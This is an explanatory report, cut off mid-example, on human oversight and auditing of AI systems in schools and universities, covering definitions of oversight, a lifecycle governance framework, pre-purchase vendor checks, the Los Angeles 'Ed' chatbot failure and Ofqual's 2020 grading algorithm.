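# Human oversight and auditing of AI systems in schools and universities, from adoption to evaluation

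## What is human oversight, and where does it enter the life of an AI system?

Schools, universities and student finance agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to teach, grade, predict and investigate. Human oversight means that assigned people monitor such a system, judge its outputs and have the power to change, stop or reverse them. Operators in aviation and nuclear power have long supervised automatic controls. Human oversight came later to education, where a wrong grade is much harder to notice than a plane losing height.

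The systems do quite different jobs. An AI tutor answers students' questions in conversation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows one that helped 159 students at a German university with weekly statistics exercises. A grading system produces marks. When exams were cancelled because of the pandemic in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted grades in line with each school's past results. About 40% of students ended up with grades below their teachers' predictions, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

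An early warning system predicts which students may drop out or fail so that staff can help them. Georgia State University in the United States runs a well-known one. Mahajan (2025), in *What is Ethical*, credits it with a 22% rise in graduation rates but gives no comparison group. Exam monitoring software such as ProctorU or Honorlock checks webcam and keystroke data for signs of cheating during remote exams. Fraud profiling scores people who receive money for their risk of fraud. For example, a grant agency might rank the students who claim a higher rate for living away from home and send inspectors to those at the top.

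Some of these systems follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. The EDPS still counts them, which seems right because a student with a wrong grade needs the same remedy whatever kind of software produced it.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared definition of human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. The word "deliberate" is important because it excludes errors caught by chance. A teacher who happens to notice an obviously wrong mark helps the student, but nobody gave her the job, trained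 her for it or set aside time for it, and she may not look next week.

On this definition, oversight succeeds when it makes harms fewer and milder. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways to achieve this, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when a chat assistant passes a distressed student to a counsellor. In error detection, a teacher has to spot the wrong mark among the right ones and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the teacher and the software together do better than either would alone. The teacher then has to leave correct marks alone as well as fix wrong ones, because a needless override is also an error.

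Researchers disagree about what human oversight covers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. They accept that this influence can come at several points in a system's life and count reversing faulty decisions as oversight, but they exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions. Gaube and colleagues include both. The EDPS acknowledges that people can oversee a system before, during and after its decisions, but focuses on oversight during operation, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

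The wide definition of oversight fits education better because it includes the people who choose a system's rules and the people who study its results. They are the most likely to catch a fault like the one in Ofqual's algorithm, whose basic rule tied a student's grade to the school's record. Someone looking at one grade at a time would have had trouble seeing that fault. The EDPS also warns against treating reviewers as a safety net for a defective system.

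An audit is narrower than oversight. It is a planned examination of a system against stated criteria, with a recorded method and result. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. A benefit audit examines whether using the system improves the outcome the institution bought it to improve, and at what cost. An audit changes nothing by itself. It becomes part of oversight when its findings reach someone who can alter the system or switch it off.

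### In the loop and on the loop

People commonly use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that includes a person. The phrase covers both an annotator who repeatedly supplies labels at a learning system's request and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use these two cases to argue that the phrase hides a causal difference between them. Their test amounts to asking whether the system would still produce a decision that takes effect if the person were removed.

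A person is in the loop if the system's decisions wait for her to act. Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. A grading tool that holds every mark until the teacher clicks "approve" works this way. If decisions keep coming without her, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. The statistics assistant, for example, answered students whether or not a tutor was reading. A person is on the loop only if there is at least one possible course of events in which she prevents, changes or overrides what the system would otherwise have done, so being able to watch the screen is not enough.

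An older scale of automation, familiar to engineers, ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Baum and Laux think these adjacent levels differ in kind. In a school, a level-five system would release marks when the teacher approves them, and a level-six system would release them on Friday unless she objects. She may not notice much difference in an ordinary week, but if she is ill and doesn't respond, the level-five system holds the marks until she approves them, while the level-six system releases them anyway.

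Being on the loop comes in three timings:

- **Live.** A person watches the system run and can act before an output takes effect. An invigilator who looks at each flag from exam monitoring software, and can dismiss it before it turns into an accusation, works live.
- **Periodic.** A person reviews logs or results at intervals and changes how the system behaves from then on. The eight statistics tutors did this: each week they gave feedback on at least five logged conversations.
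- **In advance.** A person sets limits before the system runs. A department might forbid an AI tutor to hand out full solutions, or fix the risk score above which an early warning system alerts an adviser.

Review is live if the reviewer can still stop a decision before it takes effect, and periodic if it comes later, regardless of how much time has passed. A teacher who checks a week's marks on Thursday, before their release on Friday, is doing live review with a delay, because she can still stop any of them. If she checks the same marks on Monday, her review is periodic, and in Baum and Laux's scheme it helps only the next batch of students. The scheme fits education a little awkwardly here, because schools can and do reverse marks after release, and Sterz and colleagues count such reversals as oversight.

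Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so if setting limits in advance always counted as oversight, the term would cover all of design. Baum and Laux answer that such limits count only if they concern a specific setting and a system already in service, and if people can revisit them after seeing the results. A risk threshold that the department reviews each term qualifies as oversight, while one that nobody can change until the contract ends is only a design choice.

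Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, instead sort the terms by risk, with "in the loop" for medium- and high-risk systems, "on the loop" for low-risk ones, and "human in command" where people keep ultimate authority. Their example of command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a program's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Baum and Laux would call that researcher a gate, and therefore in the loop. The on-the-loop example has a similar problem, because the software processes routine reports by itself but passes the ones it cannot handle to a person, who has to act on them. A university that reads "human on the loop" in the brochure of a vendor, the company that builds or sells the system, therefore learns very little until it asks what happens if no person acts.

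Baum and Laux's most contentious claim is that oversight always belongs on the loop, outside the process being overseen. A teacher who must click "approve" on every mark is part of the grading process, and the click alone does not make her its overseer. This is a conceptual claim, and whether such approvals catch errors in practice is a separate, empirical question. A teacher who reads every essay carefully before releasing its mark is surely overseeing something. Baum and Laux can accept that, because on their account she has two roles, keeping the process moving and watching it from outside. Schools tend to plan for the first role and assume the second comes with it. Separating them at least makes it possible to ask how much time and authority she has for the second.

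A person who holds two roles also loses some distance from the system. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician who has worked with an alarm system for so long that she has come to judge danger by the software's criteria, even when she overrules it. A student adviser who has read dropout scores every morning for five years could easily end up the same way. She would still make her own judgements, but they would be a poor independent check on the scores.

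Their remedy is partly organisational and matches the three layers Gaube and colleagues recommend. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks at patterns across many outputs and can have the system changed, and a third party enforces legal and contractual duties. In a university, these might be the adviser, an analyst who compares flags with actual dropouts each term, and a compliance officer. Dividing the roles this way makes the adviser's habits matter less, as long as the analyst does not share them.

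### Four conditions for oversight to work

Sterz and colleagues argue that even in the right position, a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk only if she understands the situation well enough, has the power to affect it, controls her own actions, and intends to do the job properly.

A person can oversee a system without understanding it perfectly, but they need to know what it is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. If an automated grader gives an essay 54 out of 100, a teacher who has the essay and the scoring guide can check the mark, while a teacher who sees only the mark has to agree or disagree on instinct. Teachers also need to understand the technology as well as their subject. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had the expertise to teach statistics, but they rated their understanding of large language models, the technology behind current chat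 assistants, at an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale.

The power an overseer needs depends on the setting. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the vendor. A pseudo-option, such as a box where a teacher can type a corrected mark that the system never uses, does not count. At the regulatory level, Ofqual set up an External Advisory Group that, according to the EDPS, had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The statistics tutors had a milder version of this problem. They wrote feedback every week, but the team used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw. This was a sensible precaution for the students, but it left the tutors unsure whether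 their work made any difference, and changes to the interface did not resolve that doubt.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Alcohol, lack of sleep and boredom can all take it away. Their example is a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A tutor reading her thirtieth conversation log about the same exercise may face the same problem. Faas and colleagues found that repetitiveness was among their tutors' main dislikes. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, which suggests that institutions can support self-control by changing how the work is set up.

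Oversight also depends on what the overseer wants. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist official who supervises an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This official has the necessary understanding, power and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common. A teacher who answers for her class's pass rate has a reason, even without malice, to correct the marks that are too low and leave the ones that are too high.

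The EDPS adopts these conditions but redefines self-control as agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. This is close to the condition about power, and it no longer covers the tired tutor. The original version is more useful for schools because most teachers have other work to do while overseeing a system.

Sterz and colleagues argue that understanding, power and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An institution therefore cannot fairly hold a teacher responsible for a bad automated mark, even one she signed off on, if it gave her no means to understand or change it.

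The main weakness of these definitions is that they require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions without specifying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that effectiveness comes in degrees and arguing that different settings need different amounts. That is fair, but a school still has to decide how many minutes to allow per essay. The conditions are more useful for finding what is missing. Time pressure, for instance, can damage both understanding and power, while good training could in principle help with all four conditions. Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight, since a teacher who must file a report every time she overrides the software may pay closer attention or may simply stop overriding it.

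### The phases of a system's life

Much of what an overseer can do depends on decisions that other people made months earlier. Overseers can override a system if someone asked for an override button before signing the contract, and they have time for oversight if someone set aside an hour in the timetable. It therefore helps to follow a system through the AI lifecycle, the phases of adoption, design, deployment and evaluation that it passes through in an institution.

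Mahajan, of the R. C. Patel Institute of Technology in India, builds the Human-Driven AI in Higher Education (HD-AIHED) framework on this idea. Mahajan argues that institutions rarely build human oversight into every phase, which leads to misaligned algorithms and unchecked biases. The framework assigns each phase to a named group, adds exploration as a fifth phase, and links the groups through twelve feedback loops. The table lists the main ones.

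| Phase | Who leads | What they decide | How feedback returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Governing body and top management | Whether a system suits the institution's aims, resources and ethical duties | Regulators, industry experts and senior academics advise; unresolved problems reopen the decision |
| Design | Deans, senior teachers, researchers and the ethics review board | Which tool to choose, how to set it up, and whether it is ready after a pilot | Managers, IT staff and ethics boards comment on the pilot; the deans' group reports to the governing body |
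| Deployment | Middle managers, IT staff, teachers, students and auditors | How to handle privacy, bias, legal and training problems in daily use | Problems from daily use go back for changes to the tool |
| Evaluation | Senior faculty, administrators, auditors and students | Whether the results justify the system | Performance gaps go to the deployment group; audit reports go to the deans' group, which passes them to the governing body |
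| Exploration | Researchers and strategists | Which future uses and partnerships to pursue | Risks and opportunities go to the evaluation group, the deans' group and the governing body |

Few universities write their own AI systems, so "design" in Mahajan's framework mostly means selecting a product, fitting it to the institution and trying it out on a small scale. This use of the word makes sense because, as Baum and Laux explain, the institution has its own cycle of design, use and inspection, all of which takes place while the vendor's product is already in service. A university that buys an AI grader does not train the model, but it does choose the scoring guide, which courses will use the grader, who sees its marks and when a teacher steps in. Those choices can do as much harm as the model can. Because the university's cycle runs inside the vendor's, the vendor may also update the product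 in the middle of a term, after the university has finished its pilot.

Exploration is planning for future use. The group in charge considers new technology, partnerships and possible expansion, and much of this is ordinary strategic planning. It matters for oversight mainly because new uses raise the questions from earlier stages again. A chat assistant that worked in statistics may do badly in law, so a proposal to extend it should go back through adoption and design.

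The three timings match these phases fairly well. People set limits in advance during adoption and design, watch the system live during deployment, and review it periodically at evaluation. Baum and Laux require that someone be able to change limits set in advance in response to results, and Mahajan's feedback loops provide a way to do this.

The framework provides little evidence that any of this works. It is a conceptual preprint by a single author, Mahajan, who built it from published studies, policy reports and existing theories. Mahajan acknowledges the reliance on secondary data and calls for longitudinal studies and primary data. Mahajan also writes that the framework was validated, but this consisted of comparing it with ethics guidelines and with accounts of what institutions had done, which does not show whether students will be better off. The next step Mahajan recommends, a large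 questionnaire for faculty, administrators and students, would not show this either. It would measure what they think of AI in their institution and would miss a wrongly flagged student who never learned about the flag.

The paper also contains a table that maps fourteen uses of AI at named universities onto the five phases. Mahajan presents it as an evidence-based evaluation, but the "evaluation" column lists tasks instead of findings. For exam monitoring at the University of California, for example, the entry is to analyse effectiveness, fairness and user satisfaction. No row reports a result, yet the last column gives a next step for all fourteen uses, which is a problem with the framework's evaluation phase. In most rows the next step is to expand the tool or extend its use. For Stanford and Carnegie Mellon it is to set up governance rules, and in no row is it to withdraw the tool. The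 University of Oxford's row covers software that reads emotions from classroom video and audio, and it ends with a plan to expand despite the stated concerns about privacy and about how to interpret such data.

Part of the problem is that Mahajan never specifies what result should end a pilot or lead to a product's withdrawal. The adoption group reconsiders its strategy if issues remain, the design group refines the tool during the pilot, and the evaluation group judges whether the outcomes justify the system. A university could set its own rule, such as dropping an AI grader if its marks differ by more than one grade from those of two experienced teachers on over 5% of scripts. The right figure is debatable, but it is best settled before the pilot, when nobody yet has a success to defend.

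The other weakness is the auditors' lack of independence. They belong to the deployment group, which runs the system, and to the evaluation group, where they sit with administrators. The ethics review board helps to choose the product and then comments on its pilot. Audit reports go first to the deans' group, which selected the tool, and reach the governing body only through that group. Mahajan mentions external reviews of bias audits in passing but does not include them in any of the phases. Baum and Laux advise that a structurally independent person should watch over those who are too close to the system. This would be simple enough to add, since the auditors could report directly to the governing body and take no part in running what they audit.

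With those repairs, the framework is still useful, mainly because it gives every phase an owner. Mahajan blames the failure of England's 2020 grading system on inadequate phased testing, and a university can find out in an afternoon whether it has the same gap by filling in the table for its own systems. It may well find that someone is responsible for adoption and deployment but no one for evaluation. Students have seats in two of the five groups, more than many committees give them, and Mahajan would also put them on ethics boards and train them as auditors.

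Gaube and colleagues provide a template with the columns that Mahajan leaves out. It covers the authority overseers have at each layer of oversight, including whether they can halt the system, and the threshold at which they must act. They tried it on four cases outside education. In the hiring case, two people had formal responsibility for oversight, and writing down their roles revealed the risk that each would leave the job to the other.

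## What can a school or university check before it adopts a system?

An institution has the most power over a vendor in the weeks before it signs, because later its staff have learned the software, its timetable depends on it, and a senior leader has usually endorsed it publicly. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that before signing a contract, US school districts usually require a vendor to answer questions about its security, agree in writing to how it will handle data, and pass a legal and privacy review. These checks can stop a product that leaks student records, but they can still let through one that does nothing for students or whose maker is about to run out of money.

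A fuller review has six steps. Each step needs someone who can judge the answer, and the institution should decide beforehand which answers would stop the purchase.

| Step | Who can judge it | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem and the best alternative without AI | Staff who teach or advise the students concerned, with a budget officer | Nobody can name the outcome that should change, or a cheaper measure would probably change it as much |
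| Ask for evidence of benefit | A researcher or analyst with no stake in the purchase | The vendor has no evidence for the AI feature itself and refuses a trial |
| Test on the institution's own students | Teachers, specialists in language learning and disability, and a statistician | The tool misses the target set before the trial, or fails one group of students |
| Check data handling | A data protection officer and a security engineer | The vendor cannot show what student data it sends, and to whom |
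| Check the vendor's finances and record | An accountant or finance officer from outside the office that wants the product | The accounts or customer references do not hold up |
| Write the contract | A procurement lawyer, with the people from the earlier steps | The vendor refuses audit access, notice of updates or workable exit terms |

A large university probably already employs most of these people, but a small district may have to borrow them from neighbouring districts or a state agency.

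### From a stated problem to a trial

The schools in Sumner County, Tennessee, started with a specific problem. Middle school reading scores had stopped rising. The superintendent, Scott Langford, told Sequeira that the district wanted to know whether AI could give students immediate feedback and show teachers where students were struggling during the lesson. That question is narrow enough to test, and it has an obvious alternative to compare against, since the same money could pay for reading specialists. A university that wants software to predict dropout should likewise compare it with hiring two more advisers, or with phoning every student who misses two weeks of classes.

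A school or university can then check the vendor's evidence, though there usually isn't much. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a brief from a US nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, covers the public claims of ten vendors, including four of the country's largest publishers. Only one vendor cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool. Two named an independent evaluator for an AI feature, but one had a certificate for bias and transparency, and the other had a rating of learning quality.

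More often, the vendors cited research on an older product, from before they added AI. In some cases that research appeared on the AI product's marketing page. A reading programme may well have raised scores in 2019, but that is little evidence of how well a chatbot added since then works. All ten vendors also promised some version of a human in the loop, but EdReports could not tell whether all of them had built in a step where a person checks.

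EdReports looked only at public material, so a vendor may have a better unpublished study. The institution should ask for any such study and find out who paid for it, which version of the product it tested and what the comparison group did instead.

General research on AI in education is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular product. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of studies that pool earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reported positive results, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched papers published between October 2025 and June 2026 for research strong enough to show cause and effect. They found 32 such papers, six of which reported on studies in US schools. A vendor can therefore cite many favourable studies even if none tested its product or involved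 students like the buyer's.

Schools could buy almost nothing if they rejected every system that lacked evidence, so it makes more sense to treat missing evidence as a reason for a trial. Sumner tried a literacy tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. A trial in one classroom can show whether the tool works at all and whether children will use it. Comparing the two halves can then show whether it helps, provided that they were alike to begin with. Sumner kept the tool, but Sequeira's account includes no reading scores from either half.

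Small trials can easily mislead. If 30 students use a tool and 30 don't, the benefit must be about 0.7 standard deviations for a standard significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and most school programmes achieve far less. A statistician should work out before the trial how many students it needs. If the district cannot spare that many, it should use the trial to look for faults and leave open whether the tool helps students.

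Teachers are good at finding faults in AI tools. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and noticed that it misread English learners or penalised them unfairly. The students noticed too. An average score across the whole class could have hidden the problem, so a trial needs people who know the students a tool is most likely to disadvantage. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 states, says adults should try any tool before students do.

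### Where the data go

The school district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires vendors to agree that all chat logs and other user data belong exclusively to the district, and to state that they will not sell student data or train AI models on it. These terms are sensible, but someone has to check whether the product meets them.

A school can rarely learn all it needs from a vendor's public documents. Of the ten vendors EdReports examined, three named specific regulations, data-sharing arrangements and the data they collect. Six had only general privacy statements, and only two mentioned AI. Companies often implied on their product pages that the AI was their own when their privacy policies or technical documents indicated a licensed model, so students' words may go to a second company the school has never dealt with. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) scored more than 100 education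 technology companies on the transparency of their public information, and the average was 4 points out of 16.

A security engineer can learn more by creating a fictitious student account, typing a few ordinary questions and recording what the product sends out. Much of that traffic leaves from the vendor's servers, where the school cannot see it, so the engineer also needs the vendor's logs or access to the code. If the vendor refuses both, the school has to trust the privacy policy for the traffic it cannot see.

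### The Los Angeles chatbot

The best-known failure of adoption in this field is a chatbot called Ed. In 2023 the Los Angeles school board, which runs the second-largest district in the United States, approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build it. Ed was an animated sun meant to answer families' questions about grades and tests in many languages, and to improve attendance and academic results. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that under the contract AllHere worked as a consultant, the district kept the rights to the chatbot, and the company had to follow the district's information security policies.

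The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, launched Ed on 20 March 2024 and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. The district later said the launch involved a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents. On 14 June AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district soon switched Ed off. It told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it dropped AllHere after "we were notified of their financial collapse", which suggests that nobody in the district had been following the company's finances. By then the district had paid AllHere about $3 million. When The Markup (2024) asked how the chatbot had performed, a district spokesperson refused to answer.

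Chris Whiteley, a senior engineer whom AllHere had laid off in April, told district and state officials that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant. He said that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad and that other companies received data they did not need. Source code he showed reporters set out how a Microsoft AI service processed prompts overseas. The chatbot responded to the single word "Hello" with a student's grades and progress toward graduation. The district replied that AllHere's contract did not allow it to store student data outside the country without written consent, which did not address Whiteley's complaint about what the software did.

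Official inquiries have disclosed little about this. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that the district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024. But *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) found no mention of AllHere in that office's reports for 2024 and 2025. Carvalho also promised a task force of outside experts, which he expected to finish in about three months, but nineteen months later it had published nothing. The data allegations therefore still rest on Whiteley's account and the code.

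The criminal cases have gone further, though none has reached a verdict. AllHere was bankrupt by September 2024. In November the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had charged the company's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). She pleaded not guilty, and as of March 2026 the court file showed no activity since September 2025.

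In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and the school board voted unanimously to place him on paid leave (Fortune, 2026). He resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reviewed the events that month.

Ed did not exist when the Los Angeles board voted, so the district had no product to test, no results to ask about and no data traffic to inspect. It could still examine its own reasons for adopting Ed and look into the company.

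The reasons for adopting the system were vague. A parent can look up a child's maths grade on an ordinary web page, and the goal to "improve academics and attendance" applies to most of a school district's work.

AllHere itself was the clearer warning. It had mainly sold a text-messaging service meant to reduce absences and, according to Keierleber and Moore, had little or no experience with AI. The indictment, as reported in Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*, alleged that Smith-Griffin told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 from 92 customers. Prosecutors say its revenue that year was about $11,000 and that it never had more than 31 clients.

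Asking for the accounts might not have been enough, since investors relied on such numbers when they put in nearly $10 million. Customer references are harder to fake if the buyer calls the customers itself. The indictment lists New York City, Atlanta and Boston among the school systems that Smith-Griffin falsely claimed to serve, and an official in any of them could have corrected the claim in a short phone call. Whether AllHere gave Los Angeles the same list is unknown. In September 2024, reporters asked the district for the bids and for records of how it had judged the company's qualifications. The district wrote back 17 months later to ask whether they still wanted the documents.

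The fifth step was therefore the most likely to expose AllHere before the contract. The finance officer should ask for audited accounts and bank records, how many months the vendor could survive on its cash, and what share of its income the new contract would provide. She should also ask who gets paid if the deal goes through. Five months before the vote, an AllHere consultant and longtime friend of Carvalho invited senior district staff to meet the company. The consultant later claimed a disputed $630,000 commission from AllHere. Keierleber and Moore could not confirm that the meeting took place, and Carvalho says he had no part in choosing AllHere. Still, a written declaration of interests would have disclosed the connection to the board. Rachel White, who studies school superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that several people should take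 part in vetting, and that a trusted person's recommendation does not replace it.

A district can't test a product that doesn't exist yet before signing, so the contract has to make payment conditional on a trial and a data check. Los Angeles could have tied one instalment to a week-long trial in a single classroom, and another to an engineer's report on where the prompts went.

### What the contract has to settle

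Audit access means that the institution, or someone it appoints, can see logs, test results and enough of the system to repeat the checks it made before buying. Without a right to this access, later audits depend on the vendor's goodwill. The contract should state which records the vendor must keep and for how long, since a university cannot investigate a disputed mark if the vendor has already deleted the log.

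Updates made after the trial are a harder problem. Courtney Allison, EdReports' chief academic officer, told Apfel in *Study* that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it difficult for schools to be sure a product works. A vendor that licenses its model from another company may not control when the model changes. A contract can require written notice, say 30 days before any change to the model or its main instructions, and let the institution postpone the change until the end of term. The institution can also save a set of cases from the trial, such as 100 essays with marks that teachers have agreed on, and run them through each new version.

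An update can also add AI to a product that a school bought years ago for another purpose. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* on a dispute in which Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. An institution should therefore secure the right to refuse new features without losing the rest of the product.

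Exit terms usually cover the return and deletion of data, help with moving to another product, and refunds. Owning a system is of little use without people who can run it. A spokesperson said the Ed chatbot belonged to the district, but the people who could run it had gone. A buyer that wants to keep a custom system needs the code, the documentation and at least one person outside the vendor who has got it working. Financial penalties are also of limited use when the vendor is bankrupt. Miami-Dade's school district, which AllHere had also left with an abandoned contract, moved to bar the company from doing business with it for three years, but little of the company remained by then.

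### Who else could do the checking

Carol Birks, Allentown's superintendent, complained to Sequeira that individual districts bear the whole burden of these decisions. Several proposals, covering different steps of the review, would shift part of that burden away from districts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) assigns most of the work to US states, with support from the federal education department. States would set common purchasing rules and require an algorithmic impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system could harm and how, before a high-risk system is used. They would also ban or strictly limit predictive policing tools in schools, encourage continued monitoring, and provide technical help and training for school leaders. The memo argues that existing powers are enough to carry out these measures.

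State help would matter most to districts with no engineer or procurement lawyer. It might have mattered less in Los Angeles, which had an inspector general, a general counsel's office and written rules against putting confidential information into AI prompts. The memo cites Ed as a case in which a vendor misused student data, but no published investigation has confirmed the misuse.

In England, the Department for Education published a national list of safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025, covering matters such as harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. A revision in January 2026 renamed them standards and added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The list therefore covers risks that a privacy check would miss, such as a tool that protects pupils' records but does their thinking for them. With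 a common list, schools don't have to write their own questions, but each school still has to find out whether the answers are true for its pupils.

In the United States, some standards are now written as contract terms. The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, drafted a rider with ten principles that districts can add to existing contracts, and Microsoft accepted it in September 2026. Keierleber reports that under the rider Microsoft may not train AI models on student or teacher data or offer companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and must report data breaches within 72 hours. If the company breaks the terms, a district can end the agreement and seek damages. Anthropic has since adopted the standards. On 2 December Microsoft added a guide that explains to parents how its AI tools work in schools and what controls teachers have.

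The rider is stronger than a voluntary pledge because a district that signs it can enforce it. By December about two dozen districts had expressed interest, which is few for a company with Microsoft's reach. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address the effects on children's well-being and learning. She is right about learning, since the reported terms cover only data and conduct, and a product could meet all of them without teaching students anything. The ban on companion chatbots does address one danger to well-being.

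Knox (2026) proposes a stricter rule in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*. No AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks a child could win a district contract until it had passed a bias test, in which an evaluator compares its responses to nearly identical work from different kinds of students. Knox would add the test to the privacy check that most districts already run, which is practical because that check already has staff and a point at which a product can fail. Someone would have to set the pass mark. A pass would apply only to the version tested, so districts would need notice of updates, as they do for any other check.

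### The cost of a heavy gate

Checks like these favour large vendors. Suppose a security audit, a bias test and an outcome study together cost $200,000. A company with 3,000 client schools spends about $67 per school, while one with 30 spends more than $6,600. Large companies also have the lawyers to negotiate contract riders and the money to pay damages, so a cautious buyer has good reasons to prefer them even when students learn more with a smaller firm's product.

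A school that waits two years for a randomised trial may get results for a version of the tool that no longer exists. Brookings argues that such trials are designed for stable products, while developers of early AI tools keep changing the model and the prompts. It prefers implementation research, which studies how a tool works in real classrooms while its developers are still improving it, and uses the results as initial evidence before any large evaluation. This approach suits a tool that helps teachers plan lessons, but the argument for it is weaker when a tool decides who gets extra help, because later improvements do not make up for the help that students missed.

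Checks before adoption will miss some of the AI tools students use. EdReports points out that students often use tutoring, translation and writing tools on their own, and that these are frequently free or paid for by families. If a district takes a year to approve a tutoring tool, its students may spend that year using one that nobody has checked.

These are good reasons to match the review to the stakes, especially given the number of products. Sequeira cites a report by the education software company Instructure in which districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, too many to take through all six steps. A program that drafts worksheets for a teacher to read needs only a data check and a short trial. One that grades or disciplines students, or talks to children alone, should get the full review.

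Sharing the work helps small vendors as well as small districts. The California Student Privacy Alliance keeps a searchable database of vendors that have signed its standard agreement, so a company does not have to negotiate privacy terms with every district from scratch. States could share trial results and security reports in the same way.

A short first contract also lets a school try a company without a long record, because the school can limit the trial to a few classrooms and pay for nothing more until it has seen the results. The school should call the vendor's other customers before signing even a short contract, which won't disadvantage a small company that has provided an accurate customer list.

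## Who should review a system's design, and what can each reviewer catch?

Once an institution decides to adopt a system, someone must decide what it will calculate, from which data, and who will count as an exception. England's 2020 A-level grading model shows how much depends on those choices. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formulas, tests and reasons in more than 300 pages, so readers can see what the exam regulator checked and what it missed. The model was a statistical procedure that used no machine learning, and anyone with the data could have reproduced a grade in a spreadsheet. A serious fault still reached students across the country, even though the reviewers were not dealing with opaque software.

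### How the model gave out grades

The government cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March 2020. Students in England usually take A-levels at 18, most in three subjects, and universities base their offers on the grades. In place of exams, Ofqual asked teachers to judge the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the students in each class.

The grades were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good student elsewhere.

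Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at forecasting their grades. For most classes it kept the ranking and replaced the grades, in four steps:

1. Work out what share of the school's students got each grade in the subject over the past three years.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's class did better or worse than earlier classes in its GCSEs, the exams students take at 16.
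3. Hand out the resulting grades from the top of the teachers' ranking to the bottom.
4. Move the boundaries between grades nationally so that the country's results come out close to the prediction for the subject.

The formula for the second step is P = c + r(q − p), where P is the predicted share of this year's students who will get a given grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past students who did. The terms p and q are the shares expected for the past students and the present class, based on national data on how students with particular GCSE results usually do at A-level. The factor r shrinks the adjustment, q − p, when GCSE results are missing for some students.

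A hypothetical school enters 20 students for biology every year. Of its last 60 students, none got an A* and three, or 5%, got an A. This year the class includes Amina, whose GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally. Her 19 classmates resemble earlier students. Ofqual sorted students into ten bands, and Amina takes the place of someone from the fifth.

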